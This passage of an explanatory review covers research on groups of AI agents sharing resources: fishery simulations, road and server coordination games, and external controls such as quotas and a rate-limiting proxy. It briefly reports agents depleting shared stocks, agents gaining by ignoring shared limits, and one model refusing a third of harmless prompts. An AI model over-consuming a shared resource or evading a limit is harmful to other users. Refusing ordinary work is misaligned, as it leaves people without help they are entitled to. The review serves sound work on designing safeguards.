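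They then tried universalisation, which draws on the question "What if everybody does that?" from moral philosophy. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone caught more than F tons, there would be fewer fish next month. The simulation calculated F, the largest sustainable catch per agent, and filled it in. With this sentence, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 months, without and with the sentence.

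| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%, 100% | 20%, 100% | 40%, 100% |
| Qwen-110B | 40%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 20%, 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0%, 100% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The sentence also corrected excessive caution. GPT-4o's fishing groups had always survived, but each agent caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons over the year. With the sentence, each caught 117.

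Moral reasoning probably doesn't explain all of this, because the sentence also included a number the agents could copy. An agent that ignored the moral question and treated F as its quota would have done just as well. Piatti and colleagues did not test the question without the number.

Information could help in this game because a patient agent benefits from restraint, as long as the others show restraint too. Suppose the lake is full and the other four agents always catch 10 tons each. If the fifth catches 11, it leaves 49 tons, which grow to 98. To refill the lake, the group then has to catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50, so the fifth agent can catch only 8. In the retry example, an agent doesn't benefit from restraint, so a universalisation prompt would work only if the model treated it as a rule to obey.

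### Replications of GovSim

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing task with three runs per model and added some models. GPT-4o-mini gave the clearest result. Without the universalisation sentence, its five agents took all the fish in the first month, ending with 20 tons each and leaving none to reproduce. With the sentence, they took the largest sustainable catch in all 12 months.

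DeepSeek-V3 managed the lake almost perfectly with or without the sentence. With the sentence, Qwen2.5-7B's average survival rose from one month to 7.7 months, but only one of its three runs lasted the full year. Two Llama-2 models emptied the lake in the first month either way.

Conversation could have a similar effect to the sentence, but it came too late for some groups. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it took too much in the first month, the others objected, and it cut its catch. The group survived in every run. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the stock collapsed before any agent could object.

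Changing the story made a large difference even without any advice. Curvo and colleagues kept the arithmetic of the fishing task but wrote a new story, in which housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes their house unlivable. Eight of eleven models lasted 12 months in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishing task. The researchers suggest that models may be averse to losses, or may have learned from training data that people take turns at chores. Either way, testing a prompt in one story is a poor guide to how it will work in others.

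All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. The agents in these studies could also talk and see each other's catches, which assistants on an anonymous interface can't do. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used newer models but did not test a universalisation prompt.

### Four messages about two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested load reports and forecasts in a game where no agent has a reason to overload anything. Every morning, 50 agents chose between two identical roads. A road used by *n* of the N commuters took

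20 + 80n/N

minutes, so each road took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly. If a share *p* of them used one road, the average trip took

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

minutes. This is lowest at an even split and reaches 100 when everyone takes the same road. Agents that tossed coins would average 60.8 minutes.

Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. It saw which roads it had taken on the previous five days and how long the trips took. The prompt asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers varied only the daily traffic broadcast and ran each version ten times, with each run lasting 60 days.

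| Daily broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 4% | 95 minutes |

The ideal figure in the middle column is 50%. With no broadcast, nearly all the agents on the slow road switched the next morning, and those on the fast road left as soon as it filled up, so the crowd moved back and forth between the roads. Broadcasting travel times reduced these swings, and broadcasting the tip nearly removed them because about half the agents followed it.

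More information did not always help. When the researchers added yesterday's travel times to the tip, 82% of the agents chose the emptier road and the average trip rose from 64 minutes to 80. Adding the same numbers to the warning reduced the average from 95 minutes to 86, but most agents still avoided the emptier road.

### Why the warning defeats itself

Suppose road A is crowded and road B is nearly empty. The broadcast reports that B is less crowded and warns that many drivers are likely to switch to it. Nearly every agent expects the others to move to B and therefore stays on A, so B stays empty and the next day's broadcast is the same. The forecast is wrong because the agents believe it, much like the shared forecasts in Arthur's bar problem.

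With 47 agents on A and three on B, a trip on A takes 95.2 minutes, while a single agent that switched to B would need only 26.4 minutes, so this is a coordination failure. Yet agents almost never switched, even though their own records showed one slow trip after another. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs to day 100, all ten stayed stuck.

The few agents that reached the empty road didn't stay there either. In a version with 20 agents, they switched back the day after every fast trip, but switched after only 3% of slow trips. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These explanations may not reflect how the model made its choice, but they fit the behaviour.

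An operator who withdraws a bad warning can expect one more day of long trips. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31, 96% to 100% of the agents at once chose the road that had been emptier. That road became crowded, and the average trip took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings shrank over the following days, and trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes from day 36 to day 50. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents can also react too weakly to news of increased capacity.

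### Warning only some agents

The two messages push agents in opposite directions, so a mixture can work better than either alone. About 69.5% of the agents that saw travel times chose the emptier road, compared with 3.8% of those that saw the warning. If a share *x* of the agents get the warning and the rest get travel times, and each agent responds as before, the share choosing the emptier road is

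0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x

which is one half when *x* is about 0.30.

In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when nobody received the warning, 65 when five agents did, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. Groups of 50 did best with 12 warned agents. The formula roughly predicts the best number of agents to warn, but it predicts a better result than the groups achieved. With five of 20 agents warned, it predicts an average split 3 percentage points from even, but the actual average was 14 points.

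Warning a minority of agents corrects an overreaction to the travel times. It does no better than giving everyone the plain tip, which produced 64-minute trips in groups of 50, or than tossing coins, which gives 62 minutes in a group of 20. The operator also has to know how strongly the agents respond to each message, which varies widely between models.

### Other models and reasoning settings

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison between the tip and the warning with other models and settings, using five runs of each. The table shows how many agents chose the emptier road.

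| Model | With the tip | With the tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning (original runs) | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 69% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The warning turned agents away from the emptier road in every case except the last, where nearly all of them already avoided it. For Claude and Gemini, the warning lengthened the average trip by only about 3 and 5 minutes. To see why, let *f* be the share of agents choosing the emptier road on a given day. The average trip over many days is then

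60 + 160[(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f]

The first term in the brackets measures how strongly the agents favour one choice on average, and the second measures how much their behaviour varies from day to day. With Claude, the warning added 12.5 minutes by making the agents favour one choice more strongly, but saved 9.8 minutes by making their behaviour vary less.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini. Under the warning, trips averaged 70 minutes with low reasoning and 75 with medium, compared with about 92 in similar runs without reasoning. None of these reasoning groups got stuck on one road, but the warning still made trips longer in all ten comparisons.

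GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in the study, showed the opposite pattern. With reasoning off, trips averaged 68 minutes under the tip and 78 under the warning. With medium reasoning, its default, all ten groups got stuck, and trips took about 92 minutes even under the plain tip. In the run the researchers examined, 88% of Luna's stated reasons under the tip mentioned other drivers, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4-mini. Luna seems to have inferred the content of the warning on its own. A model that is better at anticipating others can do worse here if all its copies anticipate the same thing.

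The agents were asked in every prompt to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged this kind of second-guessing. The study didn't test prompts without that request, so it can't show whether leaving it out would help.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in 12 groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for short trips. The six groups that saw the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

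The people did about as well as coin-tossers because some consistently took the emptier road, others consistently avoided it, and the two tendencies nearly cancelled out. The agents were much more alike. Under the warning, 98 out of 100 chose the emptier road less than 10% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody asked the people to think about how others would react. Still, it supports Arthur's suggestion that a crowd can balance itself when its members use different rules.

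Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 more groups, and everyone saw the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Average trip, everyone | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 62 minutes | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 15 | 71 minutes | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |

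The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, and people increasingly took it. With 15 agents, people chose it 91% of the time. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, which is close to what happened. People didn't need to know how many of the players were agents to do this. At the end, their average guess was between 63% and 69%, whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%.

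The people's choices also helped the agents, since agent-only groups averaged 96 minutes. But if each agent had been travelling for a client, the clients would have waited almost twice as long as the people who chose for themselves. An operator who looked only at the group's average of 71 minutes would miss this difference.

In all eight sets of groups that the researchers compared, imbalance between the roads rose with the number of agents. But the researchers had filled the groups that needed the most people first, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

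### The format of a report

Two descriptions of the same situation can lead agents to behave differently. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, placed 17 agents on a circle. At every step, each agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, stay or move back. The agents had no goal, and nobody told them to join the others.

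The researchers described the other agents' positions in three ways. One used six numbers to summarise the overall pattern. The other two were histograms giving the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. They differed only in whether they labelled a section by its centre or by its two ends. The table shows how many of six runs ended with the agents closely bunched.

| Model and distance per move | Summary | Histogram, centres | Histogram, ends |
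|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, short | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, long | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, short | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, long | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The summary leaves out detail that the histograms include, so these results could come from the information rather than the format. To separate the two, Ezaki and colleagues showed GPT the same six numbers in different layouts in 48 fixed situations. Putting the numbers in a table shifted 14.5% of the probability from one action to another on average, although more than half the situations showed no change. Adding irrelevant text shifted 41.4%. Asking the same question twice produced a difference of 6.9%. They did not test whole groups with these layouts, so it is still unknown whether layout alone can make a group bunch together.

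Agents that synchronise would be a problem on a shared service. But the agents on the circle had no shared resource to overload, and the format that bunched GPT's agents kept Claude's apart. The experiment therefore doesn't show which format operators should choose for a load report, but it gives them a reason to test the format on the models that will read it.

The routing experiment by Goodyear and colleagues comes closer to a real load report, since its agents had a goal and could slow each other down. Besides Braess's network, they tested a simpler one with two identical routes, where 18 GPT-4o agents would ideally split evenly. When the agents read a summary of past rounds, about 40% of them were on the emptier route in an average round, compared with about 15% when they read the full transcript. The transcript contained the same results plus each agent's own earlier replies, so an operator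 may get steadier behaviour by leaving those replies out.

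## How can agents with the same information be led to choose differently?

When every agent gets the same load report, they all have the same reason to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari measured how much work a group loses this way even when the shared information is correct and useful. They also tested several ways to spread the agents out.

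### A server that recovers before its report does

Sixteen agents each had one job and four rounds to get it processed. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B, or wait. Server A was down for the first two rounds, then could process six jobs a round. Server B could process two jobs a round. A server that received too many jobs accepted some at random and rejected the rest. Agents whose jobs were rejected could try again in the next round. Each agent was prompted to complete its own job before the deadline and was given no group goal.

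The agents had enough capacity to finish all 16 jobs, with two in each of the first two rounds and up to eight in each of the last two. But their capacity report was two rounds old, so it still showed A's capacity as zero in the last two rounds, when A was working again.

With the basic instructions, agents running on GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9% of deadlines in one condition. The researchers then added 69 words to the prompt, explaining that A might start at zero, could recover once to six, and would then stay available. Missed deadlines fell to 6.8%, even though the added text included neither the recovery time nor an instruction to look for the recovery. A reminder of similar length about rules already in the prompt reduced missed deadlines only to 51.6%.

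These agents could also see how many requests had succeeded at each server in the previous round. When the researchers hid those counts, the description reduced Luna's missed deadlines only from 63.5% to 56.3%. It reduced them much more, from 58.9% to 15.1%, with a longer report that, among other changes, dated each server's figures separately.

The researchers tested whether agents would try A before anyone had succeeded there. They had code send every job to B for two rounds, then let the remaining 12 agents choose. Without the description, Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 decisions. With the description and the longer report, Luna's agents chose A 58% of the time and Haiku's 99%. Luna's groups completed 7.5 of a possible eight jobs in that round, while Haiku's completed 6.1 because they usually sent nothing to B.

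### Nine jobs and eight places

The researchers next gave some groups of agents proof that A was working. Code controlled the first three rounds and sent one agent to A in the third, where its job succeeded. Nine agents then had one round left, in which A could process six jobs and B two. All nine agents in a group received the same prompt, which in half of the groups included a record of the success at A. The table gives the results for 24 groups without the record and 24 with it.

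| Model | Requests sent to A | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 52%, 99.5% | 6.29, 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45%, 100% | 5.75, 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1%, 100% | 2.12, 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93%, 98% | 6.21, 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 44%, 32% | 5.88, 4.88 |

Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests to A once they had the record. Gemini instead shifted further towards the smaller server, which the researchers could not explain. Only Sol clearly completed more jobs with the record. In an earlier set of runs with the same prompts, Luna and Haiku had sent only about a quarter of their requests to A without the record, and sharing it had added more than one and a half jobs. The benefit of good news therefore depended on what the agents would have done without it, which changed between dates.

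If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

When all nine agents choose A, they complete six jobs and leave B idle. If seven chose A and two chose B, they would complete eight. This is a coordination failure, because an agent that expects the other eight to choose A has a 6/9 chance of success at A and would certainly succeed at B. But if all nine reason this way and choose B, they complete only two jobs.

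If agents have the same prompt and cannot see each other's choices, the best they can do is each choose A independently with the same probability. The expected number of completed jobs peaks at 7.40, when that probability is about 0.74. Like the capacity-matching rule, this leaves the actual split to chance, and only about 54% of groups would complete all eight jobs.

Selfish agents could do almost as well. At the Nash equilibrium in which all nine choose A with the same probability, that probability is 0.81 and they complete 7.29 jobs on average. Self-interest therefore reduces the average by only about 0.1 jobs compared with the best independent choice, and the lack of an assigned split reduces it by another 0.6. The groups that all chose A lost a further 1.3 jobs because their agents did not vary their choices.

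### When crowding costs nothing

Sending everyone to one server wastes work only if that server can't finish all the jobs in time. Suppose *n* jobs remain, A and B can process *a* and *b* jobs a round, and *h* rounds are left. The number of jobs lost when everybody chooses A is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

The first term is the most that both servers could complete together, and the second is what A could complete alone. The loss is zero when *n* is at most *ha*.

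| Jobs left | A's capacity | Rounds left | Most they could complete | Completed if all choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

Ezaki and colleagues tested all four cases with the record of A's success. Haiku's groups always chose A at first and completed exactly the numbers of jobs in the last column. Luna's groups also lost nothing in the last two cases. When A's capacity was three, however, the record reduced Luna's completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75 because it drew agents away from a split that had nearly filled both servers.

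An operator who sees every agent choose the same server therefore needs to check the load and the deadline before concluding that something is wrong. Crowding may still cause delay. In the last case, three jobs wait for the second round if all the agents start at A, while only one waits if they use both servers.

### Telling agents about each other

The agents knew that the experiment had started with 16 jobs but not that nine were left. To test whether knowing how many others were competing would make them spread out, the researchers added the number remaining to the prompts for Luna and Haiku. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna's response depended on the report's layout. With the short report, adding the number raised the share choosing A from 71% to 92% and cut completed jobs from 7.67 to 6.75. With the longer one, it lowered the share from 100% to 80% and raised completed jobs from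 6.00 to 7.42.

The number of competitors is also information that every agent shares, like the traffic warning in Ezaki and colleagues' study, which kept about 96% of agents on one road. Knowing that the others are copies doesn't distinguish the agents either. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models questions with many valid answers, such as the name of a city, and rewarded them for answering differently from another player. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy had little effect on average.

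Ballestero and colleagues found that models gave matching answers less often when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and when they told models to list many answers and pick one at random. But even at extreme temperatures, the models matched each other more often than people did. A higher temperature also made the models worse at games that rewarded matching answers.

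### Rules that use a private number

In the server experiment, the researchers gave each of the nine agents a private random number between 0 and 1, with or without a rule for using it. A partial rule told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and left the others to use their own judgment. The threshold is about 2/9, so the rule sends two of the nine agents to B on average. A complete rule also told everyone else to choose A. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

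| Model | Prompt gives the number of competitors | No rule | Partial rule | Complete rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 6.00 | 7.33 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 6.25 | 5.25 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | 6.00 | 7.38 | 7.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 7.12 | 7.67 | 7.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 7.38 | 7.46 | 7.46 |

The partial rule made Luna's groups worse when the agents did not know how many others were left. All the agents with low numbers went to B as instructed, but so did 47 of the 87 agents that were free to choose. When the prompt gave the number of competitors, only 14 of 174 free agents went to B. The two versions ran separately, with different random numbers, so knowing the number of competitors may not fully explain the difference. But when a rule covers only some agents, the designer still depends on how the rest respond to it.

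Haiku and Sol followed the complete rule exactly. They still fell short of eight jobs because the number of agents below the threshold varied. In about 11% of groups, all nine agents draw numbers above 0.22, and the rule then sends all of them to A. Over many new draws the rule would average 7.37 jobs, so the draws in this test were slightly lucky. Luna's 7.67 under the partial rule must also be partly due to luck, because independent choices can average at most 7.40.

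### Numbers without instructions

In a direct comparison, adding a private number raised Sol's average from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.50, even though no rule mentioned the number. Sol's agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but did so in 44 of 66 cases when it was higher. They seem to have used the number to decide which of them should go to the smaller server, although the prompt never explicitly suggested this. The prompt's name for the number, "private draw", may have hinted at this use, and the researchers did not try other names.

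A number might also change behaviour just by being in the prompt. To check this, Ezaki and colleagues showed each of 24 random numbers to nine agents in each of two arrangements. The nine agents in a group all had the same number in one arrangement and nine different numbers in the other. The two arrangements therefore used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the agents were grouped.

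| Model | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol's agents chose A about 74% of the time in both arrangements, close to the ideal rate for independent choices. When the agents had different numbers, most groups split reasonably between the servers. When they had a common number, 17 of the 24 groups went to A together, and the other seven sent most of their jobs to B, the smaller server, and overloaded it. An operator who checked only how often agents chose each server would see no difference between the two arrangements.

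Haiku ignored the private number, and Luna almost entirely ignored it. Opus was not part of this control, but in an earlier test it refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a private number, and its groups completed only 5.71 jobs. Reasoning effort doesn't clearly explain which models responded to the number, since Sol used a medium setting and Gemini a minimal one. An operator would have to test each model before relying on a private number without a rule for using it.

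### A group goal with no assigned parts

All these agents were working for themselves. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave agents a purely collective goal instead. Each of four agents had to decide whether to participate in a task, without communicating. The prompt told them that the group's goal was to minimise the expected value of

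(f − 1/3)²

where *f* is the share of agents that participate. No agent had any private interest to set against this loss.

| Behaviour of the four agents | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly one participates | 0.007 |
| Each participates independently with probability 1/3 | 0.056 |
| Nobody participates | 0.111 |
| All make the same choice, participating 1/3 of the time | 0.222 |

When all four agents in a group saw the same random identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's chose unanimously. Their losses were 0.21 and 0.19, worse than if nobody had ever participated. When each agent saw a different identifier, the losses fell to between 0.04 and 0.05. Only 33% of GPT-6 Luna's groups were unanimous when they shared an identifier.

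Sol and Gemini tended to treat the identifier as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This is a sensible way to participate with probability 1/3 if every agent has its own identifier, but agents that share an identifier all make the same choice. The average participation rate was still close to 1/3, at 36% for Sol and 32% for Gemini.

The agents' mistake is partly excusable, because the prompt labeled the identifier an "agent ID" and did not indicate that other agents had the same one. When agents saw both their own identifier and a shared one, they used their own, and losses stayed low. But when agents with a shared identifier were told to choose "at random and independently of the other agents", 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

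Unique identifiers can also fail to make agents choose differently. Many systems build identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so identifiers made at the same moment start with the same digits. More than 90% of agents with such identifiers participated, because all the identifiers fell in the lowest third of the range. Losses rose to 0.39 for Sol and 0.37 for Gemini.

The study had no comparison group with private goals, so it can't show whether the collective goal improved anything. The collective goal failed for the same reason as in the collective risk game, because it didn't specify which part each agent should take. When the three models had a private random number, they all used it perfectly, participating exactly when it was below 1/3. Luna had almost ignored such a number in the server experiment, where it ran without reasoning and had no target to aim for. In this study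 it had both reasoning and a target, and either could explain the change.

### Assigned parts

Private numbers still leave the split to chance. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a limit on what chance can achieve when N agents choose among K targets with the same probabilities. The chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

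If two agents choose independently among eight targets using the same random policy, the chance that they pick different targets is at most 87.5%. If they have to clear all eight targets in four steps without a collision, the limit falls to 27%.

Agents can beat this limit if something distinguishes them and they know how to use it. Yuan and colleagues asked two copies of a Qwen3.5 model to collect eight targets within ten steps, where a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it. One agent was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". With ordinary reasoning, they collected all eight in 40.7% of runs. Asking each agent to predict the other's choice raised this to 72.7%. Asking each to divide the work for the whole team, then take the part that matched its own label, raised it to 99.3%. The labels were the same in all three versions, so a label helps only if agents connect it to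 a share of the work.

In the server problem, an operator could number the agents from 1 to 9 and send the first seven to A and the last two to B, which always completes eight jobs. Selfish agents would have no reason to disobey. An agent sent to A has a 6/7 chance of success, compared with 2/3 if it switched to B. An agent sent to B is certain to succeed, but would have a 3/4 chance if it switched to A. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium: a device recommends an action to each agent, and none gains by ignoring its recommendation. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) gives the example of two drivers at a crossing. A signal that tells one to go and the other to stop works without a penalty for disobedience, because each driver does better by obeying if the other does. Agents at B do slightly better than those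 at A, so an operator might want to rotate the assignments.

Somebody has to assign the numbers, however. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that agents drawing their own identifiers may pick the same one. If nine agents each pick a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, there is a 31% chance that at least two match. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that assigns waiting jobs one at a time and updates the remaining capacity after each. They have not tested one, and they propose comparing it with an ordinary scheduler that has the same information, which may work just as well.

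## When do limits have to be enforced outside the agents?

An operator who assigns each agent a server still relies on the agents to go where they are sent. That may be good enough if a mistake means losing only a few jobs. But if an overload would crash a service or ruin a battery, demand has to stay within capacity in every period, and no objective given to the agents can guarantee that.

Even well-meaning agents can misjudge how much they can safely take. *Dual Exam* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, describes two runs recorded under the name Claude Fable 5, one about groundwater and one about forests. In each, twelve agents shared a stock of 100 that could have supplied 50 in every round. Both groups emptied their stock in the first round. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens. Even perfect judgment wouldn't be enough, because agents that follow the capacity-matching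 rule exactly still overload the resource by chance in many rounds.

An operator also controls only its own agents. Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation whose agents spare a shared resource will quickly lose out to others whose agents don't, so the shared system has to enforce the limit. Selfish instructions spread in Willis and colleagues' simulation, which supports this argument.

A gate that lets through at most 100 requests a second protects the server behind it even if every agent is selfish, mistaken or broken. Turning away the other requests takes some work, but usually much less than serving them.

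### Quotas, queues and schedulers

| Control | What it does | Information it needs | Who has to be subject to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Sets a maximum for each user per period | Capacity, and which requests come from the same user | Every user, under a single identity |
| Queue | Holds requests until the server is free | Whether the server is free | Everyone who can reach the server |
| Admission control | Limits how many jobs are in progress | The number in progress and how many the resource can carry | Everyone who starts jobs |
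| Central scheduler | Decides which job runs where and when | Job sizes, priorities and deadlines, and the state of every server | All users and all servers |

Quotas fail when users can hide who they are. A quota per IP address would have done little against the crawlers that hit SourceHut, because they spread their requests over tens of thousands of addresses.

A queue protects the server but doesn't reduce demand. If 120 requests arrive each second and the server handles 100, 1,200 requests are waiting after a minute, and a new one takes 12 seconds to reach the front. Agents that time out and resend their requests make the queue longer.

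Admission control needs a limit that fits current conditions. In *CONCUR*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied servers that run a language model for many agents at once. The server stores calculations for each agent's conversation in fast memory, and these grow with every step. While an agent waits for a tool, the server may delete the agent's calculations to make room and then redo them when the agent resumes. In one run, this repeated work took 49% of the total time, and adding agents slowed everything down. A fixed limit on the number of agents wastes memory if it is too low and causes this repeated work if it is too high. A controller that adjusted the limit to memory conditions completed work up to 4.09 times as fast with one model and 1.9 times as fast with another.

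A central scheduler can do the most, such as sending seven jobs to one server and two to another, but it also needs the most information and control.

### HiveMind

On April 15, 2026, HiveMind's developers ran 11 coding agents through one account with a model provider. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The developers believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

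They built a program that sits between the agents and the provider, described in *HiveMind*. It changes neither the agents' goals nor their code. A request goes through this proxy in several steps:

1. The proxy counts the requests in progress. If the count is below its limit, it admits the new request, and otherwise the request waits.
2. It tracks how many requests the provider will still accept this minute and pauses agents when few are left.
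3. If the provider returns a temporary error, the proxy tries again later without telling the agent, which only notices a slow reply.
4. It raises its limit a little while replies are fast, and halves it when replies are slow or fail.

The delay before retry *k* is

dₖ = min(d_max, d_base · 2ᵏ + a random amount up to d_base)

so each wait is roughly twice the previous one until it reaches a maximum. The random part keeps failed requests from all returning at the same moment. If at least half of 20 recent requests fail, the proxy rejects everything for ten seconds, then lets one request through as a test. It can also stop an agent that has used up its token budget.

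The developers tested the proxy with a simulated provider and with simple programs in place of agents. Wasted tokens are those used by agents that later died.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors added | Agents that died without the proxy | Agents that died with it | Reduction in wasted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% | None to save |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% | 100% |
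| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% | 94% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10, with sudden delays | 60 | None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% | 48% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from retrying. In the scenario with 11 agents, seven died when the developers switched off retries, nine died when they left only the admission limit on, and none died when they switched off only the admission limit. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from, so the comparison favours any system that retries. *HiveMind* argues that agents handling their own retries would all retry at once and trigger the limit again, which is plausible, but none of the tests included such agents. The results also vary between runs. With every feature on, two of the 11 agents died in the main test and none in the test of separate features.

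The developers also ran tests on two real model servers on local machines, but these servers queue requests themselves, and no agent died with or without the proxy. The proxy is therefore still untested on a busy commercial service. It also can't restrain agents that reach the same provider without going through it.

### How computers share an internet link

The proxy's rule for changing its limit comes from congestion control on the internet, where computers share links without knowing the links' capacity or who else is using them. As Chen and colleagues explain, a sender treats lost data or slower replies as signs of congestion. It raises its sending rate in small fixed steps until these signs appear, then cuts the rate by a fixed fraction. Engineers call this additive increase, multiplicative decrease. Van Jacobson described congestion control for the internet in 1988, and Dah-Ming Chiu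 and Raj Jain analysed such rules in 1989.

Suppose senders A and B share a link that carries 22 units per round. A sends 19 and B sends 3. Each adds one unit per round, and both halve their rates after any round in which the total exceeds 22. In the next round they send 20 and 4, and the total of 24 exceeds the link's capacity.

| Overload | Rates of A and B | Rates after halving | Difference after halving |
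|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 and 4 | 10 and 2 | 8 |
| Second | 16 and 8 | 8 and 4 | 4 |
| Third | 14 and 10 | 7 and 5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 13 and 11 | 6.5 and 5.5 | 1 |

When two senders each add one unit to their rates, the difference between the rates stays the same, but when both halve their rates after an overload, the difference halves too. The senders therefore approach equal shares, although neither knows what the other is sending. If both instead subtracted the same amount after an overload, the difference would never shrink.

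The rule only works if both senders follow it. If B ignores overloads and always sends 18, A's rate ends up moving between about 2 and 4. B gains by cheating, just as an assistant gains by retrying immediately. On the internet, the rule is mostly built into networking software that users never touch. An agent that writes its own retry code has more freedom to ignore the rule, which is a good reason to run it in a proxy instead.

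### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

Hardin's herdsmen ruin a pasture that has no rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that many communities had looked after them for a long time. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions that lasting arrangements tend to share. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restate the conditions. The right-hand column gives possible equivalents for a rate-limited interface.

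| Condition | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Registered users and a defined service |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits that follow measured capacity |
| Users help to make the rules | Client companies negotiate the limits |
| Monitoring of users and the resource | A usage log that all parties trust |
| Sanctions that grow with the offence | A warning, then slower service, then suspension |
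| Accessible ways to settle disputes | An appeal against a wrongly applied limit |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Regulators accept limits that the parties agree |
| Nested layers in larger systems | Limits for each team within limits for each company |

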